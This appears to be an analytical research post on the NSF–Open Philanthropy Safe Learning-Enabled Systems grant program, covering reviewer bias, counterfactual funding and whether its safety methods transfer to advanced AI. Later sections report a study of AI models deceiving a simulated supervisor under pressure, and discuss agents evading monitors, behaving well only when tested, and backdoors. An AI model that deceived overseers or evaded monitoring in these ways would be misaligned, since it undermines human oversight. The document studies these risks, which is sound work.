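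Group discussion can make reviewers even more cautious. The literature review in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites Lane and colleagues (2022), who found that negative information from one reviewer carries disproportionate weight in a group's evaluation. One engineer who insists that interpretability can't guarantee anything might therefore outweigh several colleagues who mildly favor an interpretability proposal. Wang also cites Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), who found that NIH appears to penalize researchers who change direction when they apply to renew a grant. A similar penalty at NSF would have favored people who continued their existing work over people who wanted to move into AI safety, which is roughly what the absorption reading predicts.

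### Disagreement and luck

These effects are all biases, which push scores in a particular direction. Reviewers also disagree a great deal for no systematic reason. Wang cites Pier and colleagues (2018) to show that disagreement among reviewers can be noise. Wang also cites an earlier paper, Pier and colleagues (2017), which found that discussion brought the members of an NIH-style panel closer together but drove separate panels further apart. A unanimous SLES panel would therefore be poor evidence that another panel would have chosen the same projects.

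*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. Reviewers who habitually differed from their colleagues accounted for only 3.1 percent of the variation in disagreement. About 24 percent came from the applications, since some are harder to judge than others, and 55 percent remained unexplained. Reviewers chosen for their expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members. Such disagreement would be hard to remove by choosing different reviewers.

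*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed 81 to 82 percent of the time about whether weak applications deserved funding, but only 33 to 35 percent of the time about the top-scoring applications, whatever their expertise. In an Australian study that Wang describes, 59 percent of 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out on funding with different reviewers.

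Suppose the SLES panels rejected the weak proposals and then chose more or less at random among the good ones. Control's share of the awards would then tend toward its share of the good proposals. So the more random the panels' choices were, the more of control's majority of the awards must come from who applied and how well the rules suited them.

*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, however, found very high agreement among reviewers in a European Union grant scheme, where groups of about three experts scored each proposal and then met to reach a consensus. If the SLES reviewers also agreed closely, luck would be a worse explanation for the awards, but the reviewers could still have shared a preference, because people from the same field can agree with one another and be biased against another field.

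### How far the medical evidence carries

The evidence on disagreement applies to NSF more directly than the evidence on preferences, because researchers have measured disagreement at NSF itself. Hesselberg and colleagues cite an early study in which the reliability of a single NSF reviewer's score was between 0.17 and 0.37. Reliability is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between proposals, so most of the variation had other sources. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* gives nearly the same range, 0.18 to 0.37 across nine NSF programs, but describes it as the reliability of averaged ratings. If that description is right, individual reviewers were even less consistent than these figures suggest.

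The evaluators in the Boudreau experiment were all medical researchers, and Boudreau and colleagues warn that their findings apply better to intellectual distances within a broad field than to those between fields. Control theory and language-model research are both taught in engineering and computer science departments, but a specialist in one may never have read a paper in the other.

NIH also uses scores differently. According to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), at least three reviewers write critiques of each application. The whole panel then scores the applications it discusses, and NIH averages the scores. NIH's institutes relied heavily on cutoffs based on these scores until the policy changed in November 2025. An NSF program officer doesn't have to follow the ratings, so a biased score may affect the decision less at NSF, or the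 officer may add a different bias.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes an observational study in which AI involvement in grant writing was associated with funding success and early publications at NIH but not at NSF. However, Faherty (2026) argues in *New Science's Report on the NSF* that NSF has many of the same incentive problems as NIH, including a tendency to favor overly conservative research. Faherty also thinks there is too little research on science funding to judge most proposed reforms.

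The experiments make it plausible that reviewers prefer familiar work, but none suggests that this preference would be strong enough to produce a fourfold advantage. The rules and the pool of applicants more likely account for most of the advantage. NSF's requirements clearly suited control engineers, many of whom already knew how to apply for its grants. Records showing that NSF declined several highly rated interpretability proposals would overturn this judgment.

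### The program officers

The call lists the four program officers' divisions but not their research backgrounds, and a division is only a rough guide to a person's field. Jie Yang came from Information and Intelligent Systems, the division for core AI research. Anindya Banerjee and Pavithra Prabhakar came from Computing and Communication Foundations, whose subjects include algorithms, programming languages and formal methods. David Corman came from Computer and Network Systems and had been a contact for NSF's cyber-physical calls since at least 2014.

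The mix of awards fits the mix of divisions the officers came from. Officers tend to know the researchers in their own programs, and these officers could invite many qualified people from control and formal methods. In 2023 far fewer academics knew interpretability well, and some of them may have applied, which would have made them awkward reviewers in the same round. AI safety was a small research community working on a rapidly developing technology. In 2026 an NSF official said the agency struggles in general to recruit reviewers for such communities and technologies, according to *Washington Update*, a newsletter from FASEB, a federation of biology societies.

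Officers can also counteract a cautious panel. The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy, a US agency for energy technology, lets its program directors choose projects instead of having a panel decide. Wang reports that Goldstein and Kearney (2024) found that these directors favored proposals that reviewers disagreed about or called creative, and that short-term results were not significantly worse. An SLES officer who wanted more interpretability research could likewise have recommended a proposal that divided reviewers. Either the officers did not want to do this or they had few such proposals to choose from.

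NSF staff may also weigh the agency's two general criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts, in a way that matters here, because any argument about reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe would probably have come under broader impacts. In a staff survey reported in the National Science Board's *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026), 61 percent of respondents said they gave more weight to intellectual merit than to broader impacts. Nearly all thought it was clear how to assess intellectual merit, but little more than half thought it was clear how to assess broader impacts. The survey wasn't about SLES, but it suggests that an argument about catastrophe would have counted for less at NSF than at Open Philanthropy, where it was the main reason for making the grant.

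### How NSF's review has changed since

NSF has changed its review procedure since the SLES panels met, mostly in ways that give program officers more power. In December 2025 it reduced the normal minimum number of reviews per proposal from three to two. A staff memo, NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), attributes the change to a smaller workforce and a backlog after a 43-day government shutdown. It allows an NSF employee to write one of the two reviews when officers can't get enough outside ones. It also lets officers recommend an award without a panel discussion and shortens most panel summaries to 3–5 sentences. The public notice, NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), made the new minimum official a week later.

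A standard formula shows what a lost reviewer costs. If one reviewer's score has reliability r, the average of k reviewers has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Early NSF figures put the reliability of a single reviewer's rating between 0.17 and 0.37, which implies 0.38 to 0.64 for the average of three reviewers and 0.29 to 0.54 for two. The results of a competition like SLES would depend more on luck and the program officer's judgment if it were held today with the minimum number of reviews. The shorter summaries would also give a partner such as Open Philanthropy less information about why a panel had rejected a proposal.

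NSF's leaders now say that panels can be too cautious. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026) wrote as acting head of the agency that it would try "golden tickets", which let one reviewer champion a proposal that the rest of the panel might reject, to find good ideas that are "too divisive for committee consensus". If these tickets had been available in 2023, a reviewer on a panel of control engineers could have used one for an interpretability proposal.

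Wang's own research gives some reason to doubt that golden tickets work. Using 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024, Wang compared several ways of choosing a few more to accept and checked how often other researchers later cited the papers each method picked. When the extra places equaled a tenth of the year's accepted papers, choosing those with the highest average score beat choosing those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer by 7.75 percentile points. Choosing papers with one enthusiastic reviewer worked about as well as choosing at random.

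This evidence is the closest to SLES in subject, since the papers are about machine learning. But citations don't measure safety, and a reviewer who is alone in liking a paper at a machine-learning conference usually has the same training as the other reviewers. On an SLES panel with mixed expertise, the one person who liked an interpretability proposal might have been the only one who understood it, and the average score would then have hidden the best-informed opinion.

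In May 2026, the White House budget office proposed a much larger change, giving political appointees the power to approve grants. NSCA (2026), in comments on NSF's draft of a new guide for grants, complained that the draft required approval by an unnamed "NSF leadership official". Van Deelen (2026) reported in November that NSF had dropped its plan to align the guide with the budget office's proposal. According to FASEB (2026), the revised draft reaffirms merit review and sends funding recommendations to a "supervisory senior scientist" from the program's own leadership. The budget office has not issued its final rules, and NSF says it will decide how to respond once they are out.

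## Whether the projects would have been funded without the private money

If the $5 million gift was part of the planned $20 million, NSF put in the other $15 million. How much safety research the gift added depends mostly on what NSF would have done with that $15 million without the gift.

Suppose that without the donors, NSF would not have started the program and would have spent its $15 million on other computer science. In that case, the gift moved three public dollars into safety research for each private one and added $20 million of safety research in total.

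If NSF would have spent the $15 million on similar projects anyway, through its own safety program or its standing programs, the gift added at most $5 million, enough for about five projects of average first-round size, and only put the program's name on the rest. If NSF had been ready to pay the full $20 million itself, the gift added no funding for such projects and only freed $5 million for another part of NSF's budget.

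Most of the plausible cases lie somewhere between these two. If *f* is the share of the $15 million that NSF would have spent on similar projects anyway, the research added, in millions of dollars, is

5 + 15(1 − *f*).

| Share NSF would have spent anyway (*f*) | Public money drawn in | Total research added | Public dollars per private dollar | Break-even value of SLES research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
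| 0 | $15 million | $20 million | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | $7.5 million | $12.5 million | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | $3 million | $8 million | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| 1 | $0 | $5 million | 0 | 1.00 |

Good Ventures could have given the same $5 million directly to researchers whom Open Philanthropy had picked. The last column shows the break-even value, which is how much a dollar of SLES research must be worth, compared with a dollar of those direct grants, for the gift to have been the better choice. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker who thought most of the robotics projects were only a third as useful as the usual grants could still defend the gift if *f* was close to zero, but not if it was 0.5.

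These calculations leave out whatever else NSF would have funded with its $15 million. A donor who cares mainly about AI risk may not mind losing that other work, but computer scientists in other fields might.

### What NSF was already funding

NSF was funding this kind of research before the talks about SLES seem to have begun. In October 2020, Mario Sznaier and Octavia Camps at Northeastern University started a four-year project with almost the same name as the later program, according to CPS-VO's *Safe Learning-Enabled Cyberphysical Systems*. They wanted to build machines that learn as they operate and adapt to unfamiliar situations, but whose decisions engineers can still verify. NSF gave them $880,000, according to Northeastern University's *Creating Safe Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. The project's aim, budget and length would have suited the larger class of SLES grant.

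Other awards were similar. Sze Zheng Yong had an NSF award of $501,835 for May 2020 to April 2025, according to Arizona Board of Regents' *Towards Non-Conservative Learning-Aided Robustness for Cyber-Physical Safety and Security*. Pierluigi Nuzzo's project, described in CPS-VO's *High-Assurance Design of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Contracts*, began with the question of which design principles would make learning-enabled systems safe. NSF later asked SLES applicants for "sound design principles".

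Several SLES investigators already had NSF funding before they won their SLES awards. CPS-VO lists 167 awards for cyber-physical systems, and at least five SLES investigators lead projects on that list. NSF award numbers normally begin with the fiscal year in which NSF received the proposal, so they give approximate dates.

| Investigator | Earlier NSF project | Approximate date | SLES project |
|---|---|---|---|
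| Madhur Behl, Virginia | Safe and agile autonomous systems (2046582) | Proposal in fiscal 2020 | Stress tests for self-driving software |
| Weiming Xiang, Augusta | Trustworthy upgrades of systems that rely on machine learning (2143351) | Proposal in fiscal 2021 | Safety assessment of autonomous systems |
| Weiming Xiang, Augusta | Models and control of systems that include people (2223035) | Proposal in fiscal 2022 | The same |
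| Kyriakos Vamvoudakis, Georgia Tech | Intermittent learning for autonomous systems (1851588) | Award in 2018 | Two kinds of reinforcement learning combined |
| Kyriakos Vamvoudakis, Georgia Tech | Adversarial learning for systems that include people (2227185 and 2227153) | Proposal in fiscal 2022 | The same |
| Nikolai Matni, Pennsylvania | Robust learning for systems that rely on perception (2038873) | Proposal in fiscal 2020 | Link between offline design and use |
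| Andreas Malikopoulos, Cornell | Online learning for mixed traffic (2149520) | Proposal in fiscal 2021 | Same project as Vamvoudakis |

Behl's two projects are especially similar. The earlier one was public by November 2021, according to The American Bazaar's *University of Virginia researcher earns award for making self-driving vehicles smarter*. Behl (2025), in *Safe and Agile Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes its goal as motion planning, control and safety architectures that help autonomous vehicles respond to unforeseen events. Behl uses racing as the testbed, because race cars drive fast, close together and at the limit of their handling. The SLES stress tests are a sensible next step, and the cyber-physical program might well have funded them.

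Vamvoudakis was in a similar position, having already received an award in 2022. A poster on that project listed "instant, safe decision-making for autonomous agents" among its intended benefits (Vamvoudakis, 2024). Vamvoudakis then received an SLES award in October 2024.

These cases support the absorption reading as far as the people are concerned. For at least four of the 21 SLES projects, NSF was funding a lead investigator's work on a related subject before it posted the call. The true number is probably higher because this list covers only one NSF program.

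But they show only that NSF was willing to fund this kind of research, not that it would have funded more of it without the gift. Judging by their titles, about fourteen of the 167 awards on the list combine machine learning with safety, robustness or correctness. If NSF had put its $15 million into the cyber-physical program and the money had been divided in the same proportions, a little over $1 million would have gone to such projects. Including projects with titles about safe autonomy that don't mention learning would roughly double that amount. So even a program that supported this research spent most of its money on other subjects, such as farm sensors, power grids and medical devices.

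This estimate is probably too low. Without SLES, its applicants would have sent many of the same proposals to standing programs, and safety would have made up a larger share of those programs' submissions. At the 15 to 26 percent success rates used earlier to estimate the number of applicants, about one proposal in five would have been funded. The teams that won SLES awards were presumably stronger than average and could have tried again the following year. It seems reasonable to guess that a quarter of the $15 million would have reached similar projects this way.

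### Whether NSF would have started the program alone

NSF could easily have afforded SLES without the gift. Good Ventures contributed an average of $2.5 million a year over the two budget years, about 0.3 percent of the more than $800 million that NSF spent on AI in fiscal 2023. If the gift really was "essential", as the program's supporters put it, it probably mattered as a reason to act. The offer gave NSF staff an outside partner, a deadline and people willing to spend a year on the details.

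The size of the gift can also be used to argue that the donors mattered less. If $2.5 million a year made so little difference to the budget, NSF's staff must have wanted the program themselves and might have set it up a year or two later without help. They had been asking about learning systems in the cyber-physical call since at least 2021, and ChatGPT, which came out three months before the SLES call, made spending on AI safety much easier to justify. If NSF would have created the program anyway, the gift mainly brought it forward, which is worth something in a field that moves this fast, but less than $20 million of new research.

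The best argument that the projects would not have been funded without the donors is that NSF had the money, staff and applicants for such a program but had not started one by the time of the talks. It also does not seem to have started a successor under the same name after the joint program ended.

Suppose there was a one-in-three chance that NSF would have run a similar program by itself. In the other two cases out of three, a quarter of the $15 million would have reached similar projects anyway. Then

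*f* = 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 0.5,

and the gift added about $12.5 million of research, or 1.5 public dollars for each private one. The one-in-three figure is a guess. Someone who puts it at two in three gets *f* = 0.75 and about $8.75 million. The full three-for-one claim looks too generous, because it requires that none of this money would have gone to similar projects. The claim that the donors bought only a label looks too harsh, because it requires NSF to have been ready to spend all of it on them.

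### What the label was worth

The label itself could have mattered. Researchers choose subjects partly by where they expect to find grants, and when a federal agency names a program after a subject, it shows them and the departments that hire and promote them that it takes the subject seriously. A named program also affects applicants who don't win grants. If NSF received between 42 and 73 proposals in the first round, as estimated earlier, it turned down between 31 and 62 teams, each of which had worked out what safety would mean for an entire system.

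NSF wrote in its call that the program "aims to create a community of researchers" working on both the design of safe systems and rigorous reasoning about them. It required winners to budget for an annual meeting and encouraged their students and postdoctoral researchers to attend. These measures cost little compared with the grants, and an ordinary award to Behl or Vamvoudakis would not have brought them to a meeting with people who edit language models.

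Some evidence suggests that the call changed how one team framed its work. Matni told Mallon that "end-to-end safety" could mean several things, and that some people might use the term for a guarantee on the full system instead of its parts. His team took it to mean the whole cycle of designing a robot, using it, and feeding what it learns back into the next design. He said people were already doing versions of this ad hoc, so the call seems to have led his team to organize existing practice into a theory. It's hard to say how much of that they would have done under an ordinary grant.

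The evidence is weaker for the larger claim that the label brought new people into the field. Most SLES investigators came from control and neighboring fields and were still working there two years later. Few of them were new to safety by the standards of those fields. The people the program did bring in from other fields were mostly outside guests at its February 2025 workshop.

The workshop may have done more than the grants to promote the "AI safety" label. In the workshop report, Alur and colleagues argued that companies give safety a lower priority because it is hard to make money from, so it suits academics with government funding. They thought an AI safety research program would get separate communities to work together. They are hardly neutral, since many of them would apply to such a program. Still, supporters of an NSF program had hoped in 2022 for roughly this kind of academic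 lobbying for more public money for AI safety, and it cost the donors very little.

A fair test would compare SLES applicants just above and just below the funding line. If the funded applicants published much more on safety over the next five years than those who narrowly missed, the grants changed what people worked on. If both groups published about the same amount, either the money made little difference or the call had already changed everyone who applied. Only NSF has the names needed for this comparison.

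### The end of the program

NSF never promised a third round. In the call, it described the program as running in fiscal years 2023 and 2024. It has since archived the call and the program's web page, and it gives no reason and names no successor on the page. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have publicly explained why the program ended either.

The program is over, but in 2025 Alur and colleagues referred to "the first two iterations" of the call. The phrase may just be loose wording, or it may suggest that people close to the program thought a third was possible.

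The simplest explanation for the program's end is that it was planned to last two years. An extension would also have been difficult, because a third round would have fallen in fiscal 2025 or later, when NSF was losing staff and had a growing backlog of proposals that led it to cut the number of reviews.

The projects run for several years beyond the last awards. FindGrants, a website that copies grant records, lists NSF award 2612141, for up to $400,000, with the abstract of the Nebraska and Augusta project and an end date of July 2027. The number begins with 26, although NSF made the original awards in 2023. NSF often issues a new number when an investigator moves to another university. Yong's and Nuzzo's awards, for example, appear under new numbers and universities in a later CPS-VO list. The most likely explanation is that one of the two investigators has moved and taken the project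 along.

The copied abstract credits a partnership between NSF and Open Philanthropy, but the abstract of the Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis project does not. Even if this credit line identifies the projects the donors paid for, it doesn't show what the gift added. NSF could have charged the gift to the projects it was surest to fund anyway, and used the money this saved to fund lower-ranked projects. Those lower-ranked projects would then have been funded only because of the gift, but their abstracts wouldn't mention it.

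NSF continued to fund the subject without the donors. In 2025 it gave Ivan Ruchkin $600,000 over five years for work on learning-enabled systems that take account of the assumptions they depend on, according to University of Florida's *Ruchkin Receives NSF CAREER Award* (2025). SLES had required its applicants to state such assumptions. The later CPS-VO list includes an SLES award to George Mason University, for testing self-driving software in near-collisions, among more than a hundred ordinary cyber-physical projects, where it doesn't look out of place. CPS-VO's *Security Foundations of Safe Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes another NSF project, which protects vehicles that use reinforcement learning from attackers, a topic SLES had excluded.

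### What each funder did next

NSF's next large program in this area was AI Forge, which it announced with DARPA in 2026. The two agencies are working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main office for testing AI models. According to NSF, the program brought together representatives of the leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies, and produced a list of fifteen research challenges. University teams will lead the projects, and the partners will revisit the challenges every six months.

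The fifteen challenges cover interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. In SLES, NSF made interpretability optional and excluded research on adversaries. AI control means tools that give verifiable evidence that a model stays within set bounds, and NSF wants this work to prepare for "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". This is much closer to Open Philanthropy's 2021 request to academics than anything in the SLES call. This time, the agencies name companies and security agencies as their partners.

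NSF had also funded interpretability with its own money, giving Northeastern $9 million for a platform that lets US researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. That is nearly as much as all eleven first-round SLES teams received together, and the SLES panels funded very little interpretability work.

Neither decision is good evidence of how NSF judged SLES. A different part of NSF, its technology and partnerships directorate, represents the agency on AI Forge, and AI Forge's purpose is national security. Language models also mattered far more to the government in 2026 than they had in early 2023. But AI Forge does weaken one argument for the gift, that NSF needs a philanthropist's help to take an interest in the control of advanced AI, since by 2026, at least, it took an interest without that help.

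Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, went back to choosing its own grantees. TDAI reported that Huan Sun's two grants at Ohio State came through the funder's own call for technical safety research. One supports work on computer-operating agents that may act against the user's intentions even when nobody is trying to mislead them. The funder's larger grants go to specialist organizations. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. That grant is about seven times the gift to NSF and nearly twice the planned budget of SLES.

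If Open Philanthropy believed that each dollar it gave NSF drew in three more, it had a strong reason to offer another $5 million, but there is no public sign that it did. Perhaps its staff thought the money had drawn in much less than that, or that the projects were worth less than a quarter as much per dollar as the grants they could make themselves. They had access to the proposals and the researchers' reports, so they were in a good position to judge. But NSF may have been unwilling or too short of staff to run another round, and matching funds are less attractive to a donor who isn't short of money. Stan reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. A funder that expects this would be shorter of good projects than of money, and may not have thought that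 $15 million of public money, spent mostly on robots and vehicles, was worth another year of negotiation.

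## Whether a different set of projects protects against shared mistakes

The best argument for sending money through NSF is that Open Philanthropy's AI grantmakers might be wrong. If critics are right that the AI safety movement is close to a monoculture, its ideas for making advanced AI safe may well fail together. A funder that takes this risk seriously should want some projects chosen by people who think differently.

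The SLES panels chose differently from Open Philanthropy, giving most of their awards to control projects. But choosing different projects doesn't necessarily mean judging the same question differently. An engineer who proves that a drone can't hit the ceiling has neither agreed nor disagreed with Open Philanthropy about power-seeking AI. The engineer's work protects against Open Philanthropy's mistakes only if it could help with the same problem in cases where Open Philanthropy's own projects fail, which depends on what the methods need in order to work.

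### Two methods and what they assume

The Illinois and South Carolina project switches between a learned controller and a simpler, verified one. It builds on an older control engineering design called Simplex, in which a monitor checks at every step whether the simple controller could still bring the system to safety if the learned one stayed in charge a little longer. If it couldn't, the monitor switches to the simple controller. Engineers never have to prove anything about the learned controller, which is a big advantage because proofs about large neural networks are so hard.

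Suppose a self-driving car travels at 20 meters per second and its simple controller does nothing but brake. The brakes take half a second to respond and then slow the car by 5 meters per second every second. To stop, the car needs

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 50 meters.

On a dry road, the monitor can leave the learned controller in charge until the nearest obstacle is just over 50 meters away. On a wet road, with brakes half as strong, the car needs 90 meters to stop. If the monitor still uses the dry-road distance, it switches 40 meters too late, and the car hits the obstacle at about 14 meters per second, even though every component worked as designed.

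So the guarantee depends on the engineers' model of the car and the road, and on sensors that measure the distance correctly. The Illinois team wants the system to learn more of this from data. Tucker lists three features the team is developing: reliable estimates of uncertainty, learning during operation, and ways to verify that engineers can infer the system's state and steer it.

Only part of the design carries over to language models. If an AI agent writes and runs software, the simple controller could be a rule that halts it, or a weaker model that engineers trust more. Halting is usually safe, though perhaps not when the agent is halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database. The monitor is harder to adapt, because nobody can measure how close an agent is to misleading its user in the way they can measure a car's distance from a wall. A capable agent, unlike a car's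 steering software, might also learn to avoid setting off the monitor.

The University of Pennsylvania's kitchen-robot project has "conformal" in its title, after conformal prediction, a method that uses a model's past errors to bound its future ones. Say the robot has a vision model that judges whether water is boiling. The engineers test it on *n* calibration cases, which are cases with known answers that the model didn't train on. They give each one a score that is higher the worse the model did. For a target error rate α, they set the threshold at the *k*th smallest score, where

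k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 cases and a 10 percent target, *k* is 90. In use, the robot keeps every answer that scores at or below the threshold. If it keeps both "boiling" and "not boiling", it can't tell which is correct and can wait or look again. The robot rejects the correct answer at most 10 percent of the time.

Together with the 99 old cases, a new case makes 100. If the new case resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the 10 highest, which happens 10 times in 100. This proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it applies equally to language models and robots.

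The guarantee holds only on average, though. If 5 percent of pots have glass lids and the model gets all of them wrong, it can still meet the 10 percent target by being right about 95 percent of the others. To promise an error rate of one in 10,000, the engineers also need at least 9,999 calibration cases, and there are none for an AI takeover.

Probabilistic guarantees also depend on new cases resembling the calibration cases. Alur and colleagues call these guarantees brittle when conditions change and warn that they may miss rare events. The assumption fails most seriously for a system that can recognize a test and behaves well only then, because its behavior would make the calibration cases misleading.

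Pennsylvania's other project tries to deal with changing conditions directly. Its design phase covers only what GRASP Lab's *Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* calls the "known unknowns", so monitoring has to catch whatever the designers didn't think of. But as Alur and colleagues point out, a monitor usually lacks the correct answers while the system is running, so a kitchen robot would have no one to tell it whether the water had really boiled.

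### What one SLES team found

Three papers from 2024 and 2025 credit NSF award IIS-2331669, which is almost certainly Wisconsin's SLES award. Sharon Li is an author of all three papers and, according to Li and Jerry Zhu, leads the Wisconsin project with Zhu as co-investigator. The award number also fits the program's year and one of the divisions that ran it. The papers come from a single team, whose project was among the few that weren't about control, so they are closer to the program's best case for relevance to language models than to its average. They also credit several other funders, so none of them is solely a result of SLES funding.

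The first paper, *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024), starts with an image classifier that works on familiar categories. The researchers deploy it and collect new, unlabeled images, some familiar and some not. For each image, they calculate how the classifier's parameters would shift if it trained on that image. Familiar images cause small shifts, while unfamiliar ones tend to cause large shifts in a common direction. The method picks out the images with large shifts and trains a second classifier to recognize others like them.

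The team tested this on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories. When the detector was set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, it accepted 1.88 percent of unfamiliar ones, compared with 7.80 percent for the closest earlier method. The team also proved bounds on the error rate, which hold if there is enough data and familiar and unfamiliar images differ enough.

An AI agent could use a similar detector to recognize situations it can't handle and call a person. But the detector learns to recognize unfamiliar inputs from examples of them. That is fine for a photo classifier, or for a robot that can fall a few times without serious damage, but it's a poor defense against a failure that someone has to catch the first time it happens.

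The second paper, *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024), applies much the same idea to language models that make things up. It records a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while answering, for many unlabeled answers. It then finds the few directions in which these activations vary most, labels answers that lie far out in those directions as probably false, and trains a classifier on those labels.

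The researchers measured how often the classifier ranks a true answer above a false one, where guessing would score 50 percent. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, HaloScope scored 78.64 percent. A version trained on labeled answers scored 81.04 percent, only 2.4 points higher. When the researchers took the directions from a different set of trivia questions, HaloScope's score fell only to 76.26 percent.

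This method is useful for catching careless mistakes, and it resembles interpretability in that it reads the model's internals. But it ranks more than one in five pairs of answers in the wrong order. The researchers counted an answer as true if it was similar enough to a reference answer, and they tested models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which are very weak by current standards. They left for future work the training of a classifier that stays accurate on questions unlike those in its training data. For people worried about advanced AI, the bigger limitation is that a method for detecting errors may not detect deceit, because a model that knows the truth and says something else may look quite different inside from one that is confused.

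The third paper, *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), studies deceit directly. It gave AI models 14 connected tasks at an imaginary consulting job. A second model acted as supervisor, giving feedback and tracking how much it trusted the first. Random events added pressure, such as investors threatening to withdraw $500,000 unless a report arrived within two weeks. Afterward, a third model read the whole history and marked each exchange as deceptive or not.

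The researchers ran this 20 times for each of 11 models. Claude Sonnet 4 deceived least, in 21.4 percent of exchanges, and DeepSeek V3-0324 most, in 79.3 percent. Most of the deception was made-up information. In the two models studied more closely, deception generally rose with pressure, although GPT-4o became more honest when the pressure was greatest. GPT-4o's overall rate was 63.7 percent, compared with 29.3 percent on an existing test of deception. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that short tests can miss a lot of deception. Auditing the full history also turned up 7.1 percent more cases of deception than checking each step right after it happened.

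The result is very relevant to AI agents, which increasingly do long jobs with little supervision. But the study only measures deception and doesn't reduce or bound it. The auditor is itself a language model, though the team checked it against human judgments. Some of what it marked as deception may have been models making things up because they had no better answer. This kind of study would have fit under truthful and honest AI, one of the four areas in Open Philanthropy's 2021 request.

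Li's work is therefore closer to the donors' problem than most SLES work, but less independent of the donors. HaloScope's strongest competitor on TruthfulQA was an improved version of a method that Jacob Steinhardt helped develop, and Steinhardt also helped write Open Philanthropy's request. The paper on unfamiliar images presents its method as more flexible than an earlier one by Dan Hendrycks. Li's team improved on both methods, but it was working on problems that people in the donors' circle had helped define.

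The funding overlaps too. *HaloScope* credits SFF, presumably the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk. *LH-Deception* acknowledges Open Philanthropy. A separate grant seems more likely than the SLES contribution, because the paper doesn't mention Good Ventures, and *HaloScope* credits the same NSF award without naming either philanthropy. But NSF asked winners to acknowledge its partners, so the acknowledgment could refer to SLES. If the grant was separate, Li is an exception to the general pattern that different researchers received the two kinds of money.

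### The arithmetic of a second agenda

A made-up example shows how relevance and independence trade off. Suppose a funder already supports one research agenda that has a 50 percent chance of solving the problem, and is choosing a second. If each agenda fails with probability *p* and their failures have correlation ρ, then the chance that both fail is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

With *p* = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, this is 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45, which leaves a 55 percent chance that at least one succeeds. All the numbers in the table are illustrative.

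| Second agenda | Its own chance of success | Its chance if the first agenda fails | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 50% |
| Near copy of the first (correlation 0.8) | 50% | 10% | 55% |
| Mostly different (correlation 0.2) | 50% | 40% | 70% |
| Independent long shot | 5% | 5% | 52.5% |
| Independent, somewhat better | 10% | 10% | 55% |
| Independent, fairly good | 25% | 25% | 62.5% |

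The comparison depends on the third column, because a second agenda adds something only when the first one fails. A near copy succeeds in only 10 percent of those cases, but an independent agenda with a 5 percent chance of success does worse. The independent agenda would need a 10 percent chance to match the near copy.

The forum commenters who feared in 2022 that NSF would fund pointless projects were in effect putting such a program in the long-shot row or below it. People who praise SLES for its diversity often seem to have the 70 percent row in mind, but that row applies only if the second agenda is both different and just as promising, which having different people choose it doesn't ensure.

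Accounting for cost slightly strengthens the case for SLES. On the middle estimate of what NSF would have done anyway, the $5 million gift added about $12.5 million of research. Suppose $5 million of SLES research has a 5 percent chance of solving the problem and, generously, that this chance grows in proportion to spending. Then $12.5 million has a 12.5 percent chance, and the funder's overall chance of success is about 56 percent, slightly higher than with the near copy.

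Nobody can measure these correlations, because the problem will be solved or not solved only once. People can still argue about which row SLES belongs in, and the answer depends mostly on whether its methods could ever work on advanced AI.

### Whether guarantees can reach advanced AI

Some prominent people who worry about advanced AI think such methods are necessary. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems with three additional parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check. These parts are quite close to the specifications, stated assumptions and evidence that NSF required of SLES applicants.

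They argue mainly that testing can't provide enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. Someone could also give a model a backdoor that no feasible test would find without the trigger. Like Michael Littman at NSF, they draw a lesson from civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures eventually brought the collapse rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

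They also recommend redundancy. If two independent detectors each miss one dangerous input in 1,000, together they miss one in a million. This is the portfolio argument applied to a single system, and it has the same weakness. Two detectors trained on the same data may well miss the same inputs.

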